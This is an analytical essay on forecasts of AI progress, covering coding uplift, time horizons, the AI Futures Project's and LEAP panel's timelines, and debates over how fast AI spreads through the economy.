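Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that they are around 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the current rate. So a forecaster who thinks engineers' work is mostly easy to check should expect the Automated Coder more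 than a year earlier than one who thinks METR's tasks are typical.

### Coding uplift

The project's favourite method starts from coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus one. They think the gain grows roughly exponentially and that its value at the milestone is easier to guess than a time horizon.

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that the uplift was 2x, that it would be 20x for the Automated Coder, and that the gain (the uplift minus 1) would double every five months. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months from mid-August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

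The table shows the same calculation for other inputs, with the end value kept at 20x.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 20 months (April 2028) | 33 months (May 2029) | 53 months (January 2031) |
| 2x | 13 months (September 2027) | 21 months (May 2028) | 34 months (June 2029) |
| 4x | 8 months (April 2027) | 13 months (September 2027) | 21 months (May 2028) |

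Inputs that informed people might defend produce dates almost four years apart. The uplift assumed at the milestone accounts for little of this gap. Replacing 20x with 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date.

The full model also gives an earlier date than the simple calculation. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, who quoted the project's website, the uplift method with Kokotajlo's inputs gave a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. November 2026 has passed without an Automated Coder. The median is earlier partly because the full model's doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work, and partly because better AI speeds up AI research. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the modellers set its ceiling above 100%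 so that AI eventually does all of them instead of only getting closer to that point.

Another reader objected that uplift measures how much AI helps human coders, whereas the Automated Coder has to work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a fair sign of how much is left to automate. But suppose AI does 95% of the engineers' work instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The uplift is then 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20x, but a company that dismissed its engineers would produce nothing. Whether 20x is close to the Automated Coder milestone depends on how soon AI can do that last 5%, which we can't infer from the trend in uplift.

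### How large is the uplift today?

Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between a controlled study that found very little uplift and a staff survey that found a lot. METR (2026) began the study in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, ten of whom had taken part in an earlier round. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the earlier round, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. This time they took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals include zero.

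METR thinks these results are too low. Participants had to do half of their tasks without AI, so the developers who valued AI most were the most likely to refuse to take part. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty hours by hand. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

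The study also describes tools that were already old by August 2026. If uplift was 1.2x in November 2025 and the gain over 1x doubled every five months, uplift would have reached 1.7x by then. That is closer to Kokotajlo's 2x, but the calculation assumes his doubling time. Engineers at AI companies may also gain more than the developers METR recruited.

In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift with a geometric mean of 4x, according to the AI Futures Project. (A geometric mean gives very large answers less weight than an ordinary average does.) A survey seven months earlier had found a median of 1.25x. The gain, meaning the uplift minus one, therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened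 it again, to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly. Kokotajlo's change alone moves the forecast date by six months.

The project argues that a steady bias in these surveys does little harm to the doubling time. If staff always overstate the gain by half, the starting value is too high but the growth rate is right. But the two surveys are not very comparable, because the earlier one covered only the 30 or so heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey, used in a February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research also suggests that people answer such questions badly.

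By October the self-reports had reached about 12x. With the other inputs unchanged, that would put the Automated Coder in February 2027. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with little effort. METR also found that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be true if each person works faster but the company still has to wait for experiments and decisions. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to put 12x into the formula.

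The amount of code that engineers produce is easier to measure. Anthropic (2026) reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. From this increase, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output (Kwa 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. That a line is worth as much as before is a strong assumption, because the extra code in the firms Chen and Stratton studied did not lead to significantly more finished work.

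### AI company revenue

The revenue method uses the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, excluding chipmakers such as Nvidia. The forecasters relate revenue to capability rather than to dates, so that the forecast reflects any slowdown in building data centres or speed-up from AI research. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters then guess the leading company's yearly revenue when it first has an Automated Coder.

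Suppose, for illustration, that the end value is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow almost 15-fold. At the project's median growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year, this would take 17 to 20 months, putting the date in early 2028. An end value of $3 trillion would move the date to the second half of that year.

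Revenue is at least an objective figure, and it will soon be audited regularly. But it also depends on factors other than capability, such as prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers. Readers of the project's blog pointed out that competition can hold revenue down even as capability rises, and that trial projects and supplier-financed deals can increase revenue without any gain in capability. A company could also sell far more AI while making little progress toward AI that works without human engineers.

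Changes in market share can also distort the trend. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company's growth did. The AI Futures Project uses five- to sevenfold because it expects Anthropic's growth to slow.

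All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people guessed the inputs for each method and the same model converted them into dates. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit that they may have steered towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation. Lifland also set his own dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast.

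### When AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts that assume a fixed doubling time leave out the feedback behind an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. The AI Futures Model simulates this loop. The loop is slightly slower in the August version, which accounts for the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. Earlier versions ignored this delay.

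Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the historical pace of progress. If AI speeds progress up to 1.7 times that pace and the speed-up stays constant, the wait falls to 14 months. If instead the speed-up has risen from 1.2x to 1.7x over the past six months, and its excess over 1 keeps growing at the same exponential rate, the wait falls to about eight months. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on estimates of both the current speed-up and how quickly it has grown.

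METR's assessment of Anthropic was the first detailed outside evidence on both. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration since October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone, which is close to the result of attributing to AI 80% of the gain in METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x takes much more than a 1.7x rise in each researcher's productivity, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not increase when researchers work faster.

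Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. In response, the forecasters moved their dates much earlier. Their November update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three forecasters in the August update, gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the November forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027.

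Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the gains reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. They also went back to their August model and kept only the simulated futures with a speed-up of about 1.7x in November 2026. The median date in those was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, because most of the simulations that reach 1.7x by November are accelerating even faster than going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months would require.

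The February date is the least convincing. The model gave less than a 4% chance to what happened, so the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons, and if so, they are a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations do not have this problem, but they depend on the same short period of rapid progress.

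METR's estimate of 1.7x is also very imprecise, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3x or 3x. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration in each case, its contribution is between 1.24x and 2.6x. The low figure is within the range of 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, METR saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that seemed likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times and was not confident.

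KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He also defended the company's decision to withhold the details, saying they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. It seems right to move the forecast dates earlier because of METR's report, but a shift of more than a year could easily reverse, because it would rest on one partly secret assessment of one company.

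### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

All of these dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project was unclear about this until August, when it found that its documentation described forecasts that allowed for political obstacles, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. It chose forecasts of what is technically feasible because it considered them more informative, and the November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

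This is a sensible way to isolate the technical question, but it leaves out how people might react to what AI does. AI agents carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026, and The Indian Express describes Amodei's call for a slowdown as a response to them. Job losses could have a similar effect on governments. These reactions are most likely where AI improves fastest, because voters and officials would have the most to react to. An overall forecast should therefore lower the probabilities for early dates more than those for late dates to account for a political slowdown, unless AI reaches the forecast capabilities before anyone has time to act.

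So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Amodei published his appeal on 12 September, and METR's assessment of Anthropic, which continued until late October, found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Six weeks is too short to show whether the appeal will have any effect.

### The LEAP panel

Other forecasters expect all this to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that asks AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters about AI's development and use. It also surveys members of the public for comparison. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

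The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The question was when more than half the panellists would agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. News reports could easily drop the condition. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the experts' figures imply an overall median in the late 2050s and a chance of about 20% by 2039. (This treats the median answers as if they came from one person, so it is only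 approximate.)

The panel nevertheless expects AI to matter a great deal before then. Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's importance by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, a 24% chance that it will be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by about the same date. At least some panellists must therefore think, as Christiano does, that AI short of AGI could transform the world. Both experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's importance since the summer of 2025.

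The panel's forecasts of time horizon are easier to compare with events. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. AI had passed the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two within three weeks. A professional forecaster at Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, also underestimated progress. He or she predicted in mid-January how far time horizons would get in 2026, and by early March considered the prediction clearly too conservative.

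The experts also thought it would take until 2030 for an AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate, while superforecasters said 2028. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, yet the experts allowed at least three years, or about two and a half years per doubling. Perhaps they expected progress to slow abruptly, but they gave an equally cautious forecast in an earlier wave of the survey. In late 2025 the median expert thought AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and a new model reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

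### Why the dates are so far apart

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil both gave dates that fall between the AI Futures Project's and LEAP's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. Erdil gave later dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published two weeks afterwards.

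| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
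| Erdil, November 2026 | an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI by LEAP's definition | median 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of this spread comes from differences in the milestones being forecast. An AI that can replace AI researchers may still be unable to do much of the work in other occupations. LEAP's definition of AGI requires less skill than the AI Futures Project's, since the AI only has to beat the 90th percentile rather than the best. But the AI also has to be on sale, affordable and good enough in every office job to convince most of a large panel. Wording can also shift survey answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which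 the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

Different definitions probably don't explain most of the gap between 2027 and 2050, however. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI that beats the top experts at nearly everything will probably exist before 2030. It would be strange if such a system then stayed off the market for another 20 years, or if most of the panel denied for that long that it was AGI. The question about eight-hour tasks is also defined the same way for everybody, and the panel's answer still implies much slower progress than METR's trend.

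Part of the remaining difference arises because the panel answered in the spring, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic, which have since changed other people's forecasts by years. Another part comes from the assumption of no slowdown, which the panel did not make.

Neither applies as much to the comparison between Erdil and the AI Futures Project. They gave their forecasts within three weeks of each other, for nearly the same event, and Erdil's 20% covers an extra year. Allowing a 30% chance that a deliberate slowdown prevents the event would lower Lifland and colleagues' midpoint from 50% to 35%, which is still well above Erdil's figure. They disagree about how fast AI will improve once it does more of the research, and there is about one year of data on that question so far.

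## From what AI can do to where it is used

AI has been able to pull information out of technical documents for years, and this is among the tasks American workers use it for most. Even so, only about 60% of the workers who do this task use AI for it, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, which reports on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

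Before an AI ability comes into wide use, the system has to work reliably and cost little enough to be worth buying. It also has to fit the way people already work, the law has to allow it, and the people who depend on it have to trust it. Often someone has to pay for other things it needs, such as vehicles, power supplies or trained staff.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have run into most of these obstacles. When the LEAP panel first made forecasts about them in 2025, Waymo was the only company selling rides without a human driver in the United States. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. But in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, because several had entered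 a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

An accident rate alone doesn't show whether a system is reliable enough. Waymo's cars are safer than people on average, but they sometimes make mistakes that almost no human driver would make, and a state can withdraw permission to operate solely because of those mistakes.

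Cost and investment have also held driverless taxis back. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes one panellist who considered Waymo 30% to 40% more expensive than Uber and Lyft, and another who put its fleet at 1,500 cars. Waymo was then giving about 36,000 rides a day, or 24 per car. Americans take roughly 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, so carrying a fifth of them at the same rate would require about 113,000 cars. Even with better software, companies would still have to build those cars, although investors would have more reason to pay for them.

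### Offices, hospitals and drug companies

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, mostly runs on devices that people already own. It has spread much further than driverless taxis. Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026) reports that 45% of American workers in the St. Louis survey used it for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Among programmers, public relations specialists, personal financial advisers and executives, the share was close to 80% or higher. Even laundry workers used it, mainly for planning, communicating and looking things up.

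The harder step is fitting AI into the work of a whole organisation. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* describes a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees from February 2026. Half of them used AI at work, but only 13% used it every day. In organisations that had adopted AI, only about one employee in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Most of those who used it said it made them more productive, but the gains were in single tasks. Code review also made it hard to fit AI into the wider work of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

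Many experts had expected health workers to use AI for diagnosis and treatment plans, but The New Republic reports that few do. They may not trust AI with sensitive information, or they may not trust its work, and the survey doesn't show which. People who repair machines use AI more than expected, to look up which tools they need and how best to make a repair. A mistake in medicine can kill the patient, and a doctor may not learn for months whether the AI's advice was good, while a mechanic finds out quickly.

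Drug companies need legal permission to sell a new drug, and getting it takes years. One of LEAP's panellists noted in 2025 that a new drug typically takes more than ten years to get through the American approval process, and that no drug discovered with AI seemed to have entered the last phase of trials. Another reasoned that because about 9% of the drugs then entering trials had come from AI, AI's share of approvals ten years later should be only slightly higher. The panel's median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 5% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. This was one of the few questions on which they were clearly more bullish than the experts.

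Murphy and colleagues also asked experts which obstacles would look serious by 2030. The median expert expected 40% of the panel to say that unreliability had significantly slowed adoption, and 40% to say the same of the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work. The figures were between 30% and 35% for regulation, cultural resistance and poor data, and lower for cost. The experts' answers varied widely, and on regulation the middle half ranged from 20% to 60%.

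### LEAP's forecasts of use

The panel also forecast how much Americans would use AI in four ways. The table gives the experts' median answers from 2025.

| Share of the US total | Baseline | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 8% | 18% | not asked |
| Electricity that AI servers use | 1% (2024) | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% (July 2025) | 10% | 15% | 30% |
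| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% (see below) | 7% | 20% | not asked |

The experts' forecast that driverless rides will make up 7% of all trips in 2027 already looks much too high. The Forecasting Research Institute dated its baseline to the end of 2024 but calculated it from the 250,000 rides a week that Waymo reported in April 2025. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. By the institute's method, that is about 0.5% of all trips (500,000 ÷ 7 ÷ 13.6 million daily trips). The share would have to rise 13-fold to reach 7%, and almost fourfold to reach the 2% that superforecasters predicted.

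Waymo's rides took about 19 months to double. If they keep doubling at that rate, they will make up about 2.6% of trips in the middle of 2030. The median superforecaster expected 8% and gave a 75% chance of more than 4%. One panellist had assumed that Waymo's fleet would grow 2.3-fold a year, but its rides have grown about 1.55-fold a year. This calculation counts only Waymo, so the forecasts could still come true if Tesla starts carrying passengers without drivers on a large scale, as some panellists expected.

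Work hours are closer to the forecast, though partly by luck. The panellists saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of the St. Louis economists' paper. The economists later revised their range to 1.6–6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 4% for 2025 was therefore slightly below the revised midpoint for the previous year. The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 was nine times the baseline they saw. The same growth from the revised midpoint would give 37%.

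*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a related series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, gives a rough idea of progress since then. It shows that AI saved workers 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. If the share of work hours in which people use AI grew in proportion, it rose from 4.1% to about 5.5%. At the same annual growth rate, it would reach about 19% by the middle of 2030, close to the experts' forecast and well above the 10% that members of the public expected. Both figures come from workers' own reports, and the starting point is very uncertain.

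Growth also differs a lot between fields. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in scientific occupations rose from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1% a year later. It had been 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, so some of the movement is probably noise.

Even an accurate count of the hours in which AI helps can be misleading. One panellist imagined a brief that takes five hours to write by hand and 30 minutes with AI. Written by hand, the brief takes up 12.5% of a 40-hour week. If the writer uses AI and fills the spare time with other tasks done by hand, AI has helped with only 1.25% of that week's hours. If AI writes the brief alone, the figure is zero. The measure works when AI helps people a little, but gets worse as AI takes over whole tasks.

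The electricity forecast implies that growth in AI's share of American electricity will slow quickly. The share would grow by 59% a year until 2027, by about 20% a year from then until 2030, and by less than 6% a year in the 2030s. Panellists with low forecasts cited power shortages, slow construction, more efficient chips and the risk that investors lose patience. Those with high forecasts argued that cheaper computing would lead people to use more of it. A 7% share would be about one and a half times what all American data centres used in 2025. No official body reported AI's share when the panel answered, so even the 1% baseline is the institute's estimate.

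AI companions face fewer obstacles than the other three because nobody has to redesign a workplace or build a fleet of cars. Their use depends mainly on whether people want them. Panellists who expected rapid growth cited widespread loneliness and the quarter of adults under 30 who had already tried a companion. Sceptics thought most people would find them unfulfilling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 68% of experts said AI would make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. That fits the panel's forecast that daily use will double between 2030 and 2040, although AI could also have this effect on people who never use a companion.

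### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

Their argument depends on separating stages that forecasts of capability treat as one. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay. The first stage is a method, such as a large language model. The second is a product built on it, such as a code editor with AI. In the third, early adopters make simple apps with the product. In the last, people adapt to the technology, perhaps by having software made just for them. Developers can speed up the first stage by spending more on chips, but the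 later stages depend on how fast people, firms and institutions change. Tests of a model are also weak evidence of whether a product built on it is useful.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for a motor. The gains came once they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which required new buildings, new methods and workers with different skills.

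Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung lets computers do new tasks with less custom programming. Language models are on a high rung, since a user can often just describe the task. But according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor think the innovation and diffusion that follow are slow, messy and dependent on people, and that buying more chips won't speed them up.

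"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption will be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool from the medical records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on surveys to describe AI use at work as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but use reaches half of workers in only 40% of occupations and on fewer than 3% of job tasks. The working paper of the same name behind those figures (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) adds that people doing very similar work differ widely in whether they use AI.

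The workers in that last finding can mostly buy the same models, so the difference between them must come from something other than the models' capability, such as habit, skill, an employer's rules or personal taste. Exame reports that workers who had used AI for at least six months tended to use it for more tasks. Perhaps they had learned what it is good for, which would mean that use deepens only as fast as people gain experience. But keen users also start earlier, and they might have used it for more tasks from the beginning.

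The electricity precedent is less convincing. Factory owners had to tear out shafts and belts to use electric motors, whereas most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need to use AI. AI could also help companies reorganize their work around it, while an electric motor could not help redesign a factory.

### Can AI carry out its own adoption?

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work needed to adopt it. Companies that wanted computers had to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software, and many put it off. An AI that can do most knowledge work can do those jobs too. A company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems the next. The AI could also plan how to train the employees.

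Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the "diffusion gap" as the time from then until AI does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way. He calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer gap. It accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years, and almost all of the probability he gives to one of more than ten.

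He still expects regulation to give way eventually. Many jobs need no government approval, and success in those would provide evidence that AI is safe and effective elsewhere. He notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years. California's freeway ban counts slightly against his view, because it came after Waymo had gathered an enormous amount of favourable evidence, though the ban covered only freeways.

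Alexander also estimates the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. His median is four years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 75% chance of less than ten. Because four years is shorter than his ten-year estimate for AGI's spread, he concludes that in most futures superhuman AI arrives before AGI has finished spreading. If the two gaps are independent and both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, his numbers imply about a 64% chance of this. The chance is higher if the gaps are linked, as they probably are, because fast AI progress would shorten both. So even someone who believes that AI can install itself may expect superintelligence to arrive before AGI is fully in use.

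The argument works better for some steps than for others. Connecting software, cleaning up data and writing instructions are knowledge work, and AI could do a great deal of it. But proving that a system is reliable takes experience with it. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% sure that an AI makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one patient in 10,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such mistake in n patients is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. The hospital therefore needs about 30,000 patients without a fatal mistake, however capable the AI is. Many hospitals together could collect those cases in weeks, but only if they were already willing to try the AI.

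Responsibility is even harder to hand over. An AI could review the code that piled up in Chen and Stratton's firms, but each firm would then have to decide whether to let AI check AI. A manager who worries about taking the blame may refuse even when the AI is better than the staff. Rivals who accept the risk would work faster and put pressure on such managers, but it also takes years for firms to go bankrupt and for new ones to grow.

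The LEAP experts expected unreliability and integration to be bigger obstacles than regulation, which puts them closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to Alexander. But they were forecasting the years up to 2030, while Alexander was writing about the time after AGI. The experts and Alexander could both be right if AGI removes the first two obstacles and leaves mostly regulation.

Others object to the word "normal" more than to the forecast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A slow transformation could still end in something unprecedented. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it doesn't affect the prediction about speed.

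### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

The two sides disagree less about the next two years than their rhetoric suggests. Neither expects AI to be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2028. Alexander's figures imply only a few per cent chance of that, because he gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and expects its diffusion would usually take several more years. In his most likely scenario AGI arrives in 2031, and AI does more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

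The two views imply different patterns of adoption. If AI can increasingly install itself, small firms without technical staff should catch up with large ones, and a company should need weeks rather than years to go from buying an AI system to relying on it. AI use should also grow much faster in unregulated office work than in medicine and law. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even unregulated firms will change slowly, because their main obstacle is reorganising the work. Each new model would add users and speed up single tasks, but delays would shift to whatever people still have to check or decide.

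The St. Louis survey can test part of this. Fewer than 3% of job tasks now have a majority of workers using AI. A rise to 20% by the end of 2028 would be strong evidence against the slow view, while a figure still under 5% despite much better models would weaken the idea that AI removes its own obstacles. The share of work hours is a less fair test because, if Alexander is right, AI will be doing more and more tasks with no worker present to report them. On its recent trend, that share would reach about 12% by the end of 2028.

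## What AI is expected to do to growth and jobs

Economists expect AI to get much better by 2030 but to make the American economy grow only slightly faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

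Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and no freelance programmer or bookkeeper can outperform it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but it does not have to be in use.

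| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts (companies and policy) | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Economists therefore gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, almost the same as the AI experts did. They also made four forecasts of the economy, one overall and one for each of the three scenarios. The table gives their median forecasts overall and for rapid progress. Growth rates are averages over the five years before each date, and total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it.

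| United States | Starting point | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
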